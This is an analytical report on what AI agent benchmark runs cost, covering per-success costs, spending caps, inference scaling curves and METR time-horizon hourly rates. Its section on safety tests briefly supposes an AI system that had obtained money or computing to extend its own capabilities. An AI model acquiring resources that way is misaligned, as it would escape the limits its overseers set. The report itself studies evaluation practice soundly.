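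In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. Their software started the runs on hundreds of virtual machines, logged every model call and calculated the cost at the list prices of 24 September 2025. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each on average.

Testing one agent on all of ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, cost $13 on average, while Online Mind2Web, in which agents operate websites, cost more than $450. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half the cost of the whole project. The published averages are therefore lower than they would have been with a complete set of runs.

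On eight of the nine benchmarks, at least one cheaper run was as accurate as the most expensive run, or more so. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in the BrowserUse harness cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. The two runs used different models and different harnesses, and the ninefold difference in cost reflects both.

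Higher reasoning effort did not reliably improve accuracy. In 21 of 36 comparisons with the same model, harness and benchmark, accuracy stayed the same or fell. The paper's abstract says accuracy fell in the majority of runs, but the count of 21 includes ties. "High" effort was also modest by current standards. For Anthropic's models it meant 4,096 reasoning tokens, whereas a single response from a reasoning model can now use tens of thousands. The finding is therefore weak evidence about how the high budgets of 2026 affect accuracy.

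However, agents of similar quality still differ widely in price. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) compared two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, on building statistical models from data. The median run cost $0.60 with Codex and $4.19 with Claude Code, for results of comparable quality. More expensive runs of the same agent were not consistently better, except with Claude Code on one brain-imaging task.

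### Bills from 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs many models through its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. In June 2026, the company put the cost per task at $1.78 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $3.25 for Claude Fable 5, the most expensive model in the comparison. In November, it found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cost about 17% less per task than Gemini 4 Carbon and scored slightly higher. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol offered the best score for the money at most price levels.

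The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that Fable 5 cost $3.48 per task on a set of strategy and operations tests, more than 100 times the $0.03 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Fable 5 scored 12 points higher.

These averages cover a mix of tasks that changes between versions of the index. Fable 5 scored 60 on the June version and 50 on the version that Artificial Analysis announced in September. A cost per task from June is therefore not comparable with one from November, even though both have the same name.

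*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists, each with an answer that a program can check. The calculations apply known methods to new cases, and a world expert could do a typical one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex at maximum effort with web access, solved 49 of the 50. The whole run cost $116.28, or $2.33 per problem.

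*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) has 56 much longer tasks, which physicists built from their own research projects. Each project had taken at least two weeks. The agent has to study the literature, plan and carry out the research, and write a paper. A run passes only if its numbers are right and the paper meets every essential requirement in the physicist's marking scheme. GPT-6 Astra, again in Codex at maximum effort, cost $26.91 per run on average and passed 23% of its runs. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest pass rate, 27%.

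The most expensive software runs come from *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed by the research group Epoch AI and the evaluation group METR. An agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code, though it can run the original and read the documentation. Its version must match the original's output on every test, including hidden ones. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. On one of the largest tasks, a single run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives Opus 4.7 an overall solve rate of 56%, the best at the time. By comparison, many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, and the OpenHands runs on SWE-bench Verified that Huang analysed cost $0.42 each.

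Each success costs more when most attempts fail. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra proved one conjecture and disproved another. The other 66 attempts reached the spending limit, for a total of $19,800, so each resolved conjecture cost about $10,000.

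| Benchmark | Date | Model and harness | Tasks and runs | Total bill | Average per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues | October 2025 | 9 models, several harnesses | 21,730 runs | about $40,000 | $1.84 |
| TheoPhysEval, Chandra and colleagues | October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 50 tasks, 1 run each | $116 | $2.33 |
| TheoPhysEval | October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 50 tasks, 1 run each | $240 | $4.81 |
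| FrontierPhysics, You and colleagues | November 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex | 56 tasks, 3 runs each | about $895 | $5.33 |
| FrontierPhysics | November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 56 tasks, 3 runs each | about $4,520 | $26.91 |
| MirrorCode (gotree), Epoch AI | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Epoch AI's harness | 1 run | $251 | $251 |
| MirrorCode (a very large task) | June 2026 | Epoch AI's harness | 1 run | $2,600 | $2,600 |
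| *FrontierMath Erdős* | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (pre-release), evaluators' harness | 68 tasks, 1 run each | about $20,000 | about $300 |

The FrontierPhysics totals are the average cost multiplied by 168 runs, and the Erdős total assumes that every attempt cost the full $300.

### From cost per attempt to cost per solved task

Chandra and colleagues ran five agents on the same 50 problems and published every bill, so the costs can be compared directly. These are the figures for runs with web access, at developers' per-token prices.

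| Agent | Bill | Solved, of 50 | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Codex | $37.42 | 27 | $0.75 | $1.39 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Antigravity | $95.01 | 34 | $1.90 | $2.79 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | $116.28 | 49 | $2.33 | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | $240.43 | 46 | $4.81 | $5.23 |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | $311.71 | 21 | $6.23 | $14.84 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $95.01 for 50 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra cost $116.28. Gemini was therefore 18% cheaper per attempt, at $1.90 compared with $2.33. But Astra solved 49 problems and Gemini solved 34, so Astra was 15% cheaper per problem solved, at $2.37 compared with $2.79.

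For the same bill, Gemini would have needed to solve 41 problems to remain cheaper per solved problem. Each agent made only one attempt per problem, so luck may have changed its score by a few problems. But in a second set of runs, without web access, Gemini was also cheaper than Astra per attempt ($1.81 versus $1.90) and more expensive per solved problem ($2.92 versus $2.07).

DeepSeek is the cheapest on both measures, but it left 23 problems unsolved. Astra solved the 27 problems DeepSeek solved and 22 more, for an extra $78.86. That is $3.58 for each additional problem, compared with Astra's average of $2.37. Whether DeepSeek is the better buy depends on how much the answers it missed are worth, which cost per solved task does not measure.

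Ranking agents by cost per success instead of cost per run is most likely to reverse their order when they differ more in success rate than in cost. On FrontierPhysics, GPT-6.1 Sol at maximum effort and GPT-6 Astra one setting lower both passed 19.6% of their runs, at $5.33 and $19.21 per run. Because their pass rates are equal, Astra costs 3.6 times as much as Sol on either measure. Sol's list prices are a fifth of Astra's, so it probably used about 40% more tokens.

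### Task length

With the same harness and effort setting, GPT-6 Astra cost $2.33 per run on one physics benchmark, TheoPhysEval, and $26.91 on another, FrontierPhysics, nearly 12 times as much. A TheoPhysEval problem requires one calculation, while a FrontierPhysics task requires a research project and a paper. The gap in cost per success was even wider, at $2.37 against $116, because Astra passed far fewer of the FrontierPhysics tasks.

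A phrase like "the cost of AI physics research" could thus mean either of two figures that differ by a factor of almost 50. Any average over tasks of different lengths has the same problem, including the Intelligence Index and Kapoor and colleagues' $1.84.

Working time does not reliably predict what a run costs. The 14-hour gotree run cost about $18 an hour, and the 19-day MirrorCode run cost less than $6 an hour. An agent may spend hours waiting for a program to finish while using almost no tokens.

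### Spending caps

When most runs hit a spending cap, the average cost mainly reflects where the evaluator set the cap. The $300 average on the Erdős conjectures doesn't show how much it would have cost to resolve the 66 that remained unresolved, or whether Astra could have resolved them at any price.

The cap also affects which successes count. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices when the evaluation took place, so the harness metered Astra's spending at the lower prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. As a result, Astra's actual budget was larger than the intended $300. It disproved a third conjecture for $405, but *FrontierMath Erdős* excludes this success from the main score because the attempt would have stopped at the intended limit. The failed attempts also used the larger budget, so the actual bill exceeded $20,000.

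MirrorCode limits tokens instead of dollars, so the dollar budget for an attempt depends on the model's prices. On the current leaderboard, Epoch AI allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. If all 10 billion were cached input, they would cost $5,000 on Claude Opus 5 and $10,000 on GPT-6 Astra.

The seven-day limit would have cut off the 19-day run. Epoch AI's original paper set no time limit but allowed only 1 billion tokens for all but the largest programs. Epoch AI warns against comparing scores from the two set-ups, and the same caution applies to their costs.

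Chandra et al. set no limit on tokens or money, but stopped work on most problems after eight hours. You et al. stopped every run after ten hours. A time limit favours faster models, whatever their price. It also makes a slow model's failures look less expensive, because those runs would have cost more if they had been allowed to continue.

### Failures, crashes and marking errors

You et al. counted a run as a failure if the model caused it to end early, for example by using up the sandbox's memory. They reran the task if the sandbox disappeared or the provider's service failed. Rerunning is sensible for measuring a model's ability, but a customer may have to pay for both the crashed run and its replacement.

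On three of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues examined closely, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Some of these agents might have failed anyway, but part of the cost per solved task in such a benchmark comes from defects in the test. In one case, the results were worthless because a harness for an airline customer-service benchmark contained actual test examples. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after they had paid for the runs.

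Leaving out failed runs can make a weak setting look cheap. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test of how agents use tools, includes failed runs when it counts output tokens per solved task. In one of its two conditions, Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort and 9,741 at medium effort. Low effort was meant to save tokens, but it used the most per solved task because so many of its runs failed.

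Marking errors change the cost per success but not the total bill. Physicists checked all 168 of GPT-6 Astra's runs from an early round of FrontierPhysics and found nine that had been wrongly marked as failures, some because the task was unclear or the required precision too strict. Correcting them raised the number of passes from 25 to 34, which lowers the cost per pass by 26%. Chandra and colleagues also corrected several reference solutions after experts found that Astra's answers were right and the reference answers were wrong. Evaluators tend to examine the leading model's failures most closely, so weaker models may also have passes that were marked as failures.

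The cost of a solved task also depends on the definition of success. Epoch AI describes gotree as solved, but the best AI versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, and MirrorCode officially requires all of them. Under that rule, the $251 did not produce a solved task, though for most users the program would be just as useful as one that passed every test.

Repeated runs also make the cost per solved task ambiguous. Astra's 168 runs on FrontierPhysics produced 39 passes, at a cost of $116 per pass. Astra passed some tasks more than once, so it solved only 17 different tasks, at $266 each. The $116 figure is the better estimate for someone who plans to make one attempt at each of many similar tasks, while the $266 figure suits a laboratory that pays for three attempts at every task.

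### Caching, subscriptions and other computing

On TheoPhysEval, 92% of Astra's input was cached. Without the caching discount, its $116 bill would have been about $411, or $8 per problem. Li and colleagues reported an undiscounted cost of $397 per task for Astra. A similar saving would reduce that to about $110.

Chandra and colleagues point out that the cached share of input also depends on the state of the provider's servers, so the same work may cost more on one day than on another. Artificial Analysis began including cached input in its cost reports in June 2026, so its earlier figures are a poor baseline for later ones.

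Token counts are no substitute for dollar costs either, because prices per token differ between models. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 607 million tokens on the 50 physics problems and Astra used 37 million, yet Gemini's bill was lower. Claude Opus 4.1 was among the most efficient choices on three of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues ranked agents by tokens, but on only one when they ranked them by cost, because its price per token was so high. Cost rankings can also change without any new runs, since prices can change quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release.

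Some evaluators use a subscription instead of paying per token. Chandra and colleagues paid $180 for a GLM 5.3 subscription that covered both sets of runs, which would have cost $683 at the usual price per token. This lowered the cost per solved problem from $14.54 to $3.83. A user with the same plan would also save money, but the saving reflects how the company sells access, and the plan's limits may rule it out for larger projects.

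The reported costs for both physics benchmarks cover only model usage. They exclude the virtual machines that Chandra et al. rented and the graphics processors that You et al. gave agents access to for the heavier tasks.

### Variation between repeat runs

Few evaluators run the same agent often enough to measure how much its cost varies. *AI Agents That Matter* reports five complete runs per agent and plots the lowest, average and highest total cost. This was affordable at HumanEval prices, but five runs of the $2,600 MirrorCode task would cost about $13,000.

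The two sets of TheoPhysEval runs show roughly how much a model's total bill can vary. When Chandra and colleagues repeated the 50 problems without web access, Astra's bill fell by 18% and Opus 5.5's rose by 15%, while Gemini's and DeepSeek's changed by 5% or less. Losing web access must explain some of the change, so ordinary repeats might differ less. A total over 50 problems seems reliable to within about 20%, which is precise enough to distinguish Astra's cost from Opus 5.5's, but not to be sure that Gemini costs less per attempt than Astra.

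The cost of individual runs varies much more. On FrontierPhysics, Astra's median run cost $15.24 and its average run cost $26.91. The most expensive 5% of runs cost $90.77 or more each and made up at least 17% of the total cost. Part of this spread comes from differences between tasks, not just from variation between repeat runs of the same task. For a user starting an unfamiliar task, a budget based on the median would often be too small.

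Average costs from a few runs are unreliable. All three of Astra's figures fit a lognormal distribution, in which a few values are very large. If costs follow that distribution, the standard error of an average is about 46% with ten runs and about 11% with 168.

Astra's pass rate is also uncertain, at 23.2% plus or minus 6.4 percentage points (You et al.). Even if the cost of $26.91 per run were exact, the cost per pass could be between $91 and $160. The true range is somewhat wider, because three runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together and so provide less information than runs of three different tasks.

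## Experiments that raise the budget and watch the score

Most published cost figures come from runs at a single budget, so they don't show what the same agent would have scored with half the money or ten times as much. Comparing an expensive agent with a cheap one doesn't show this either, because the two usually differ in model or harness as well. To measure the effect of spending more, researchers have to keep the model, tasks and rules the same and change only the budget.

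### One long run or several separate runs

The cheaper design gives every run one large budget and records when it first reached its best answer. An agent that solves a task after 3 million tokens counts as a failure at 1 million and a success at 10 million, so one set of runs yields a whole curve. McFadyen and colleagues worked this way. If run i ends with score s_i and first reached it after κ_i tokens, its score at a budget of t tokens is

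S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the curve is the average over all runs.

The other design uses separate runs for each budget, which costs more. ARC Prize did this when it ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort.

The two designs can give different results when an agent is told its budget. METR points out in a note on capability measures that they match only if each run depends on what has already happened, not on what the agent expects to come. An agent with 1 million tokens may take the quickest route to an answer, while one with 10 million may spend the first million reading the code. The longer run then scores zero at the 1-million mark, even if the same agent could have solved the task within 1 million tokens if told that was its limit. Reading scores from one long run therefore tends to understate performance at small budgets and overstate the gain from large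 ones. METR thinks agents should ideally know their budget, but considers the size of the effect unclear. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, the prompt after each answer invited the model to refine it or try another approach, and did not mention how many tokens remained.

A score curve taken from one long run also cannot fall, because each point shows the score of the best answer so far. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in runs without feedback, scores dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a medical test, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A user who sees only the final answer would get a lower-scoring answer than the curve suggests.

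### Five benchmarks at up to 30 million tokens

McFadyen and colleagues tested three generations of Anthropic's models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. The tasks were command-line work (TerminalBench), software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro), advanced mathematics (FrontierMath), medical conversations (HealthBench) and expert questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam). They ran each model ten times per task, five of them with feedback on whether each answer was right, for a total of almost 24,000 runs.

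The paper reports tokens rather than dollars, but its appendix puts the cost of a run of up to 100 million tokens on a related cyber test at about $80. The table below applies that rate, $0.80 per million tokens. The hypothetical agent run priced earlier at Claude Opus 5's list prices cost $1.42 per million, so actual costs could easily be twice those in the table.

| Benchmark | Usual budget and tested budget, in tokens | Gain in score (points) | Gain per doubling (points) | Extra cost per run, at most | Extra cost per additional success, at most |
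|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 | $2.16 | $170 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | $11.20 | $4,100 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 | $7.20 | $62 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 | $3.95 | $33 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 | $7.99 | (partial credit) |

The costs are upper limits at that rate, because many runs stopped before using the whole budget. The rate is probably too low for HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where the model has no tools and a larger share of the tokens is likely to be output.

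McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on the two software benchmarks would rise little beyond their usual budgets. This seems right for SWE-Bench Pro, but TerminalBench scores rose little mainly because the budget increased by only 37%. Per doubling of the budget, they rose almost as much as FrontierMath scores. *More compute, more capability*, a UK AI Security Institute post on the same research, starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports that a tenfold increase in budget raised performance on the software tasks by about 25%. The apparent benefit of a larger budget therefore depends a good deal on the starting budget.

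The FrontierMath gain is the least certain. It is measured on 12 public problems, so each problem is worth 8 points, and some of them may have been in the newer models' training data.

McFadyen and colleagues called a curve flat if the last doubling of the token budget before the cap added less than about 0.3 points. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens but had flattened on HealthBench by 16,000. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models flattened early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, five of the six models flattened without feedback, but with feedback both Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 were still improving at 5 million tokens.

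A score curve is sometimes flat because the runs stopped before spending the extra budget. The harness ended a run when a second model judged three successive answers to be equivalent. Without feedback, every HealthBench run ended this way before using up its 10 million tokens, while about a third of TerminalBench runs used up theirs. The flat HealthBench curve is good evidence that these models ran out of new answers in this harness, but much weaker evidence of what 10 million tokens of actual work on a medical question would achieve.

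Feedback also helped more on some benchmarks than on others. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it was not. On SWE-Bench Pro the gains were closer, at 16 points with feedback and 13 without, probably because an agent can run the code and check much of its own work.

McFadyen and colleagues then tested whether ten short runs would solve more tasks than one long run using the same total number of tokens. Ten short runs raised the share of tasks solved from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but by only 3 to 6 points on the three benchmarks where agents use tools. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs. These scores count a task as solved if any of the ten runs succeeded, even if a user could not tell which one.

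### What newer models do with a large budget

A newer model can beat an older one by solving tasks the older one never solves, by solving the same tasks more often, or by needing fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. A task counts towards a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. The analysis covers the five benchmarks and a set of 71 short cyber exercises.

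Reach grew on all six benchmarks. From the oldest model to the newest, the estimated chance of solving a task of average difficulty at least twice rose by 63 points on FrontierMath and 49 on the cyber exercises, but by less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability rose by 10 to 61 points on every benchmark except HealthBench.

Efficiency improved less evenly. The number of output tokens per solution fell by about three quarters on the cyber exercises, half on HealthBench, a third on TerminalBench and a fifth on SWE-Bench Pro. It showed no clear change on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. If output tokens made up most of the cost, a newer model priced 50% higher per token would therefore cost about the same per solution on TerminalBench and more on SWE-Bench Pro.

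Newer models score higher on average, but according to AISI, they do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord argued that moving a score curve to the left, so that every score costs a constant factor less, is a modest achievement, and that a steeper curve or a higher ceiling is a better sign of progress. By that standard, the newer models did well on TerminalBench, FrontierMath and the cyber exercises, where their curves were steeper and higher. An index that tracks the price of reaching a fixed score would miss most of this improvement.

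Extra spending on inference has not let old models catch up cheaply. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that performance levelled off past some number of tokens in every release period it covers. It estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute at inference to make up for it.

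### Cyber tasks at up to 100 million tokens

The longest runs in McFadyen and colleagues' data come from The Last Ones, a test that Folkerts and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. The test is one scenario in a simulated company network, divided into 32 steps, and the score is the share of steps completed. At $0.80 per million tokens, a budget of 10 million tokens costs $8 and the full 100 million costs $80.

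Three of the five models were still completing more steps as they approached $80. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had plateaued at a low level, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the newest, had plateaued near the top. AISI estimates that the whole scenario would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested finished with a budget under 30 million tokens, or about $24, so a test capped at $8 would have recorded no completions. Folkerts and colleagues, whom METR quotes, credit newer models both with using tokens more efficiently and with continuing to make progress where older ones stall. The exact shape of each curve is uncertain because each model had only five runs on a single scenario.

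AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the testing company Irregular, covers shorter exercises. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate, and about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. Irregular, which allowed 1,000 turns per run, paid under $1 for easy tasks, up to $20 for most hard ones and nearly $100 for a few.

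In these experiments, the cost per success first fell and then rose as the budget increased. Very small budgets produce almost no successes, and very large ones mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests the budget with the lowest cost per success as a sensible choice for evaluators. That is good advice for a buyer who wants to solve many tasks for the least money. An evaluator looking for the hardest task a model can solve needs a larger budget, because models solve some tasks only above that point.

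A token cap limits agents most on long tasks. For 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled person takes. Tokens rose as a power of human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs five to ten times the tokens. AISI also gives round numbers of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. The figure for a week is inconsistent with the exponents, which imply that a 40-hour week needs at most 40 times as many tokens as an hour. A billion tokens would cost $800 at the rate used here, but this is therefore an unreliable estimate of the cost of a week's work.

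The cap also changes a model's time horizon, which AISI measures as the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, rather than the usual, less strict 50%. For the best models on AISI's cyber exercises, the time horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget went from 2.5 million tokens ($2) to 50 million ($40). Across the past year's models, the trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

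### The price of the next gain

The pattern of equal gains per doubling goes back to work on repeated sampling. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

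Brown and colleagues found that the share solved often rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of samples. In this log-linear form, with x for spending,

s(x) = a + b log₂ x

every doubling adds b points. The 250 samples amount to almost eight doublings, so b is about 5. Gaining another 5 points means spending as much again as everything spent so far. Ord notes that charts with a logarithmic cost axis make this look like steady progress, although the cost of each further point grows exponentially.

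Under a power law, s(x) = c x^α, every doubling multiplies the score by the same factor. METR regards this as the other common pattern, and economists use it for the returns to human research. It cannot hold indefinitely for a success rate, which stops at 100%, but it can suit an open-ended score such as the speed of a program. Brown and colleagues fitted a third form, the exponentiated power law, which does respect that ceiling:

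s(x) = exp(−A x^−β)

All three curves can pass through the same two measurements, 15.9% at one sample and 56% at 250 samples. This table extends each curve, assuming a hypothetical price of 10 cents per sample.

| Form | Solved with 500 samples ($50 per problem) | Samples needed to solve 80% | Cost per problem at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 65.6% | 1,200 | $120 |
| Log-linear | 61.0% | 6,800 | $680 |
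| Exponentiated power law | 60.6% | 24,000 | $2,400 |

At twice the tested budget, the scores predicted by the last two forms differ by less than half a point. Their predicted costs for reaching 80% differ by a factor of 3.5, and the power law's is much cheaper than either. Two data points, like those for o3-preview's 172-fold increase in computing, are not enough to determine which form applies, so the cost of the next gain can't be estimated from them.

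Brown and colleagues' curves also apply only where each answer can be reliably checked. Without such a check, picking the most common answer or letting another model choose stopped helping after several hundred samples, according to a passage of their abstract that METR quotes. OpenAI's Noam Brown (2026) puts the limit for majority voting at under 100 samples in his lecture slides, *RL for LLMs*. More samples don't help when a model gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one, because they make that wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

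### The Erdős unit-distance problem

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. After mathematicians checked the proof, OpenAI gave its models the problem again with varying amounts of computing and plotted how often they succeeded.

Researchers interviewed in OpenAI Podcast's *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem* said the success rate rose with compute and reached almost 50% at the largest budget. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* describes the chart the same way. At a 50% success rate, the cost-of-pass is twice the cost of an attempt. But OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of tokens or the price, so nobody outside the company can convert the curve to dollars.

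The curve is also a poor guide to what a mathematician would pay for an answer to some other open problem. OpenAI drew it for a problem its model had already solved, one of a larger collection it had tested the model on. On the 68 Erdős conjectures described earlier, GPT-6 Astra succeeded only twice within the intended limit. A mathematician would also have to spend time checking the answer. OpenAI's mathematicians at first thought the unit-distance proof must be wrong, and they began to believe it only after about a day without finding a mistake.

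### Spending caps in safety tests

Developers and governments test models for dangerous abilities, including skill at cyberattacks, before deciding what safeguards they need. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A better-funded user could get more from the same model, and so could an AI system that had obtained money or computing. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. At $0.80 per million tokens, spending about $38 more per attempt could therefore change whether the model looks harmless.

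In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the abstract of a 2026 talk, Noam Brown argues that safety tests typically allow less than $100, while a state could spend $10 million. The budget would have to double nearly 17 times to grow by that factor of 100,000. At a constant 5 points per doubling, the score would rise by 83 points, which is more than many tests have left before the maximum score. The gains must therefore slow at some point, and a test that stops at $100 cannot show where. Brown also calls for full curves of score against budget, and for safety frameworks that take high-budget use into account.

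The same problem affects rules that sort models by the computing used to train them. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) use "inference gain" to mean the ability added by extra computing when a model is run, and argue that such rules become less effective as more progress comes from sources like this. MIRI's estimates are somewhat more reassuring. If performance levels off and a better-trained model stays ahead at every budget, a training threshold still captures part of the risk.

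A curve that has flattened is much more useful for safety than a low score, because it shows how little a larger budget would improve the result in the same set-up. The clearest case is Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, which stopped making progress well short of the end and so probably would not have benefited from a larger budget. Another harness might still get the model past the point where it stalled. If a curve is flat because the harness ended the runs early, as on HealthBench, it doesn't show whether a larger budget would help. For cyber tasks, the version with feedback is usually more relevant, since an attacker can see whether an attempt has worked.

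AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", at which a model has stopped solving new tasks. Finding them may be expensive. Five runs on each of 71 exercises, at the $10 average for a 50-million-token limit, cost about $3,550 per model. If every run used ten times that limit at $0.80 per million tokens, the total would be $142,000. Long runs also take time, and Noam Brown observes that the only sure way to learn how an agent behaves after a month is to run it for a month. AISI therefore also hopes to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheap ones. This requires measurements at enough different budgets to distinguish between possible curves, because two points on SWE-bench Lite were compatible with anything from $120 to $2,400 per problem.

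## Cost per hour of human-equivalent work in METR's run records

As AI models complete longer tasks, the cost of a single run tends to rise. For someone who could hire a person instead, this matters only if the cost grows faster than the wages it replaces. Two analysts tested this using METR's records of agents working on software tasks and reached different conclusions. In December 2025, Toby Ord found moderate evidence that frontier models were becoming less affordable, and that some already cost about as much per hour of work as an engineer. In spring 2026, a reply on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimated the cost at about 3% of an engineer's pay, with no upward trend.

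### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled contractors to attempt them, and for most tasks it defines the length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the current suite has 228 tasks, and experts set the length for 29% of them because too few people succeeded.

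METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each agent gets six runs at every task, up to a limit on tokens and time. METR then fits a curve to all the results:

P(success) = σ(β (log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when t = h, so h is the time horizon. Every task affects the fit, so successes on four-hour tasks can raise the time horizon of an agent that fails most four-hour tasks.

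Ord first asked METR for the total cost of testing each model. METR replied that these totals would mislead, because it wants the best performance a model can reach and keeps spending well past the point where it helps. If one model stops improving at $5 per task and another at $40, but METR spends $50 per task on both, their totals could be similar even though the first model needed only an eighth as much. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, reports that the performance of most models it tested levelled off far below their token limits.

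METR had made its own rough cost comparisons. Kwa and colleagues valued human work at $143.61 an hour, based on the average salary of a Google engineer at level L4, and found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of the human cost. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026), an interview from September 2025, METR researcher David Rein said METR was using a limit of about 8 million tokens. He said using that many tokens on longer tasks was at least ten times cheaper than paying an expert, but he expected very long tasks to become expensive.

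### Ord's hourly costs

METR's page on GPT-5 includes a chart that plots the time horizon a model reaches against the maximum spending per task. METR ran the models at one large token limit and worked out the results for smaller budgets by counting runs unfinished at those budgets as failures.

Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used the chart to calculate

hourly cost = budget needed to reach a time horizon / length of that time horizon

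The hours are hours of human work, not the time the agent takes. Both axes are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. For each model, Ord drew the line of this kind that just touches the curve, and they meet at the model's "sweet spot", where its hourly cost is lowest. Ord describes this as the point where diminishing returns set in, but they begin earlier. By the sweet spot, the extra time horizon from the next dollar has already fallen to the average per dollar so far.

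The curve flattens beyond the sweet spot. Ord defines the "saturation point" as the point where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so that spending 10% more extends the time horizon by only 1%. Ord acknowledges that the choice of a tenth is somewhat arbitrary.

| Model | Point on the curve | Hourly cost | Budget per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | sweet spot | $0.40 | |
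| Grok 4 | sweet spot | $0.40 | |
| Grok 4 | start of the final plateau | $13 | |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 | about $10 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 | about $240 |
| o3 | sweet spot | $40 | |
| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks | $350 | about $525 |
| Human engineer | lowest rate | $120 | |

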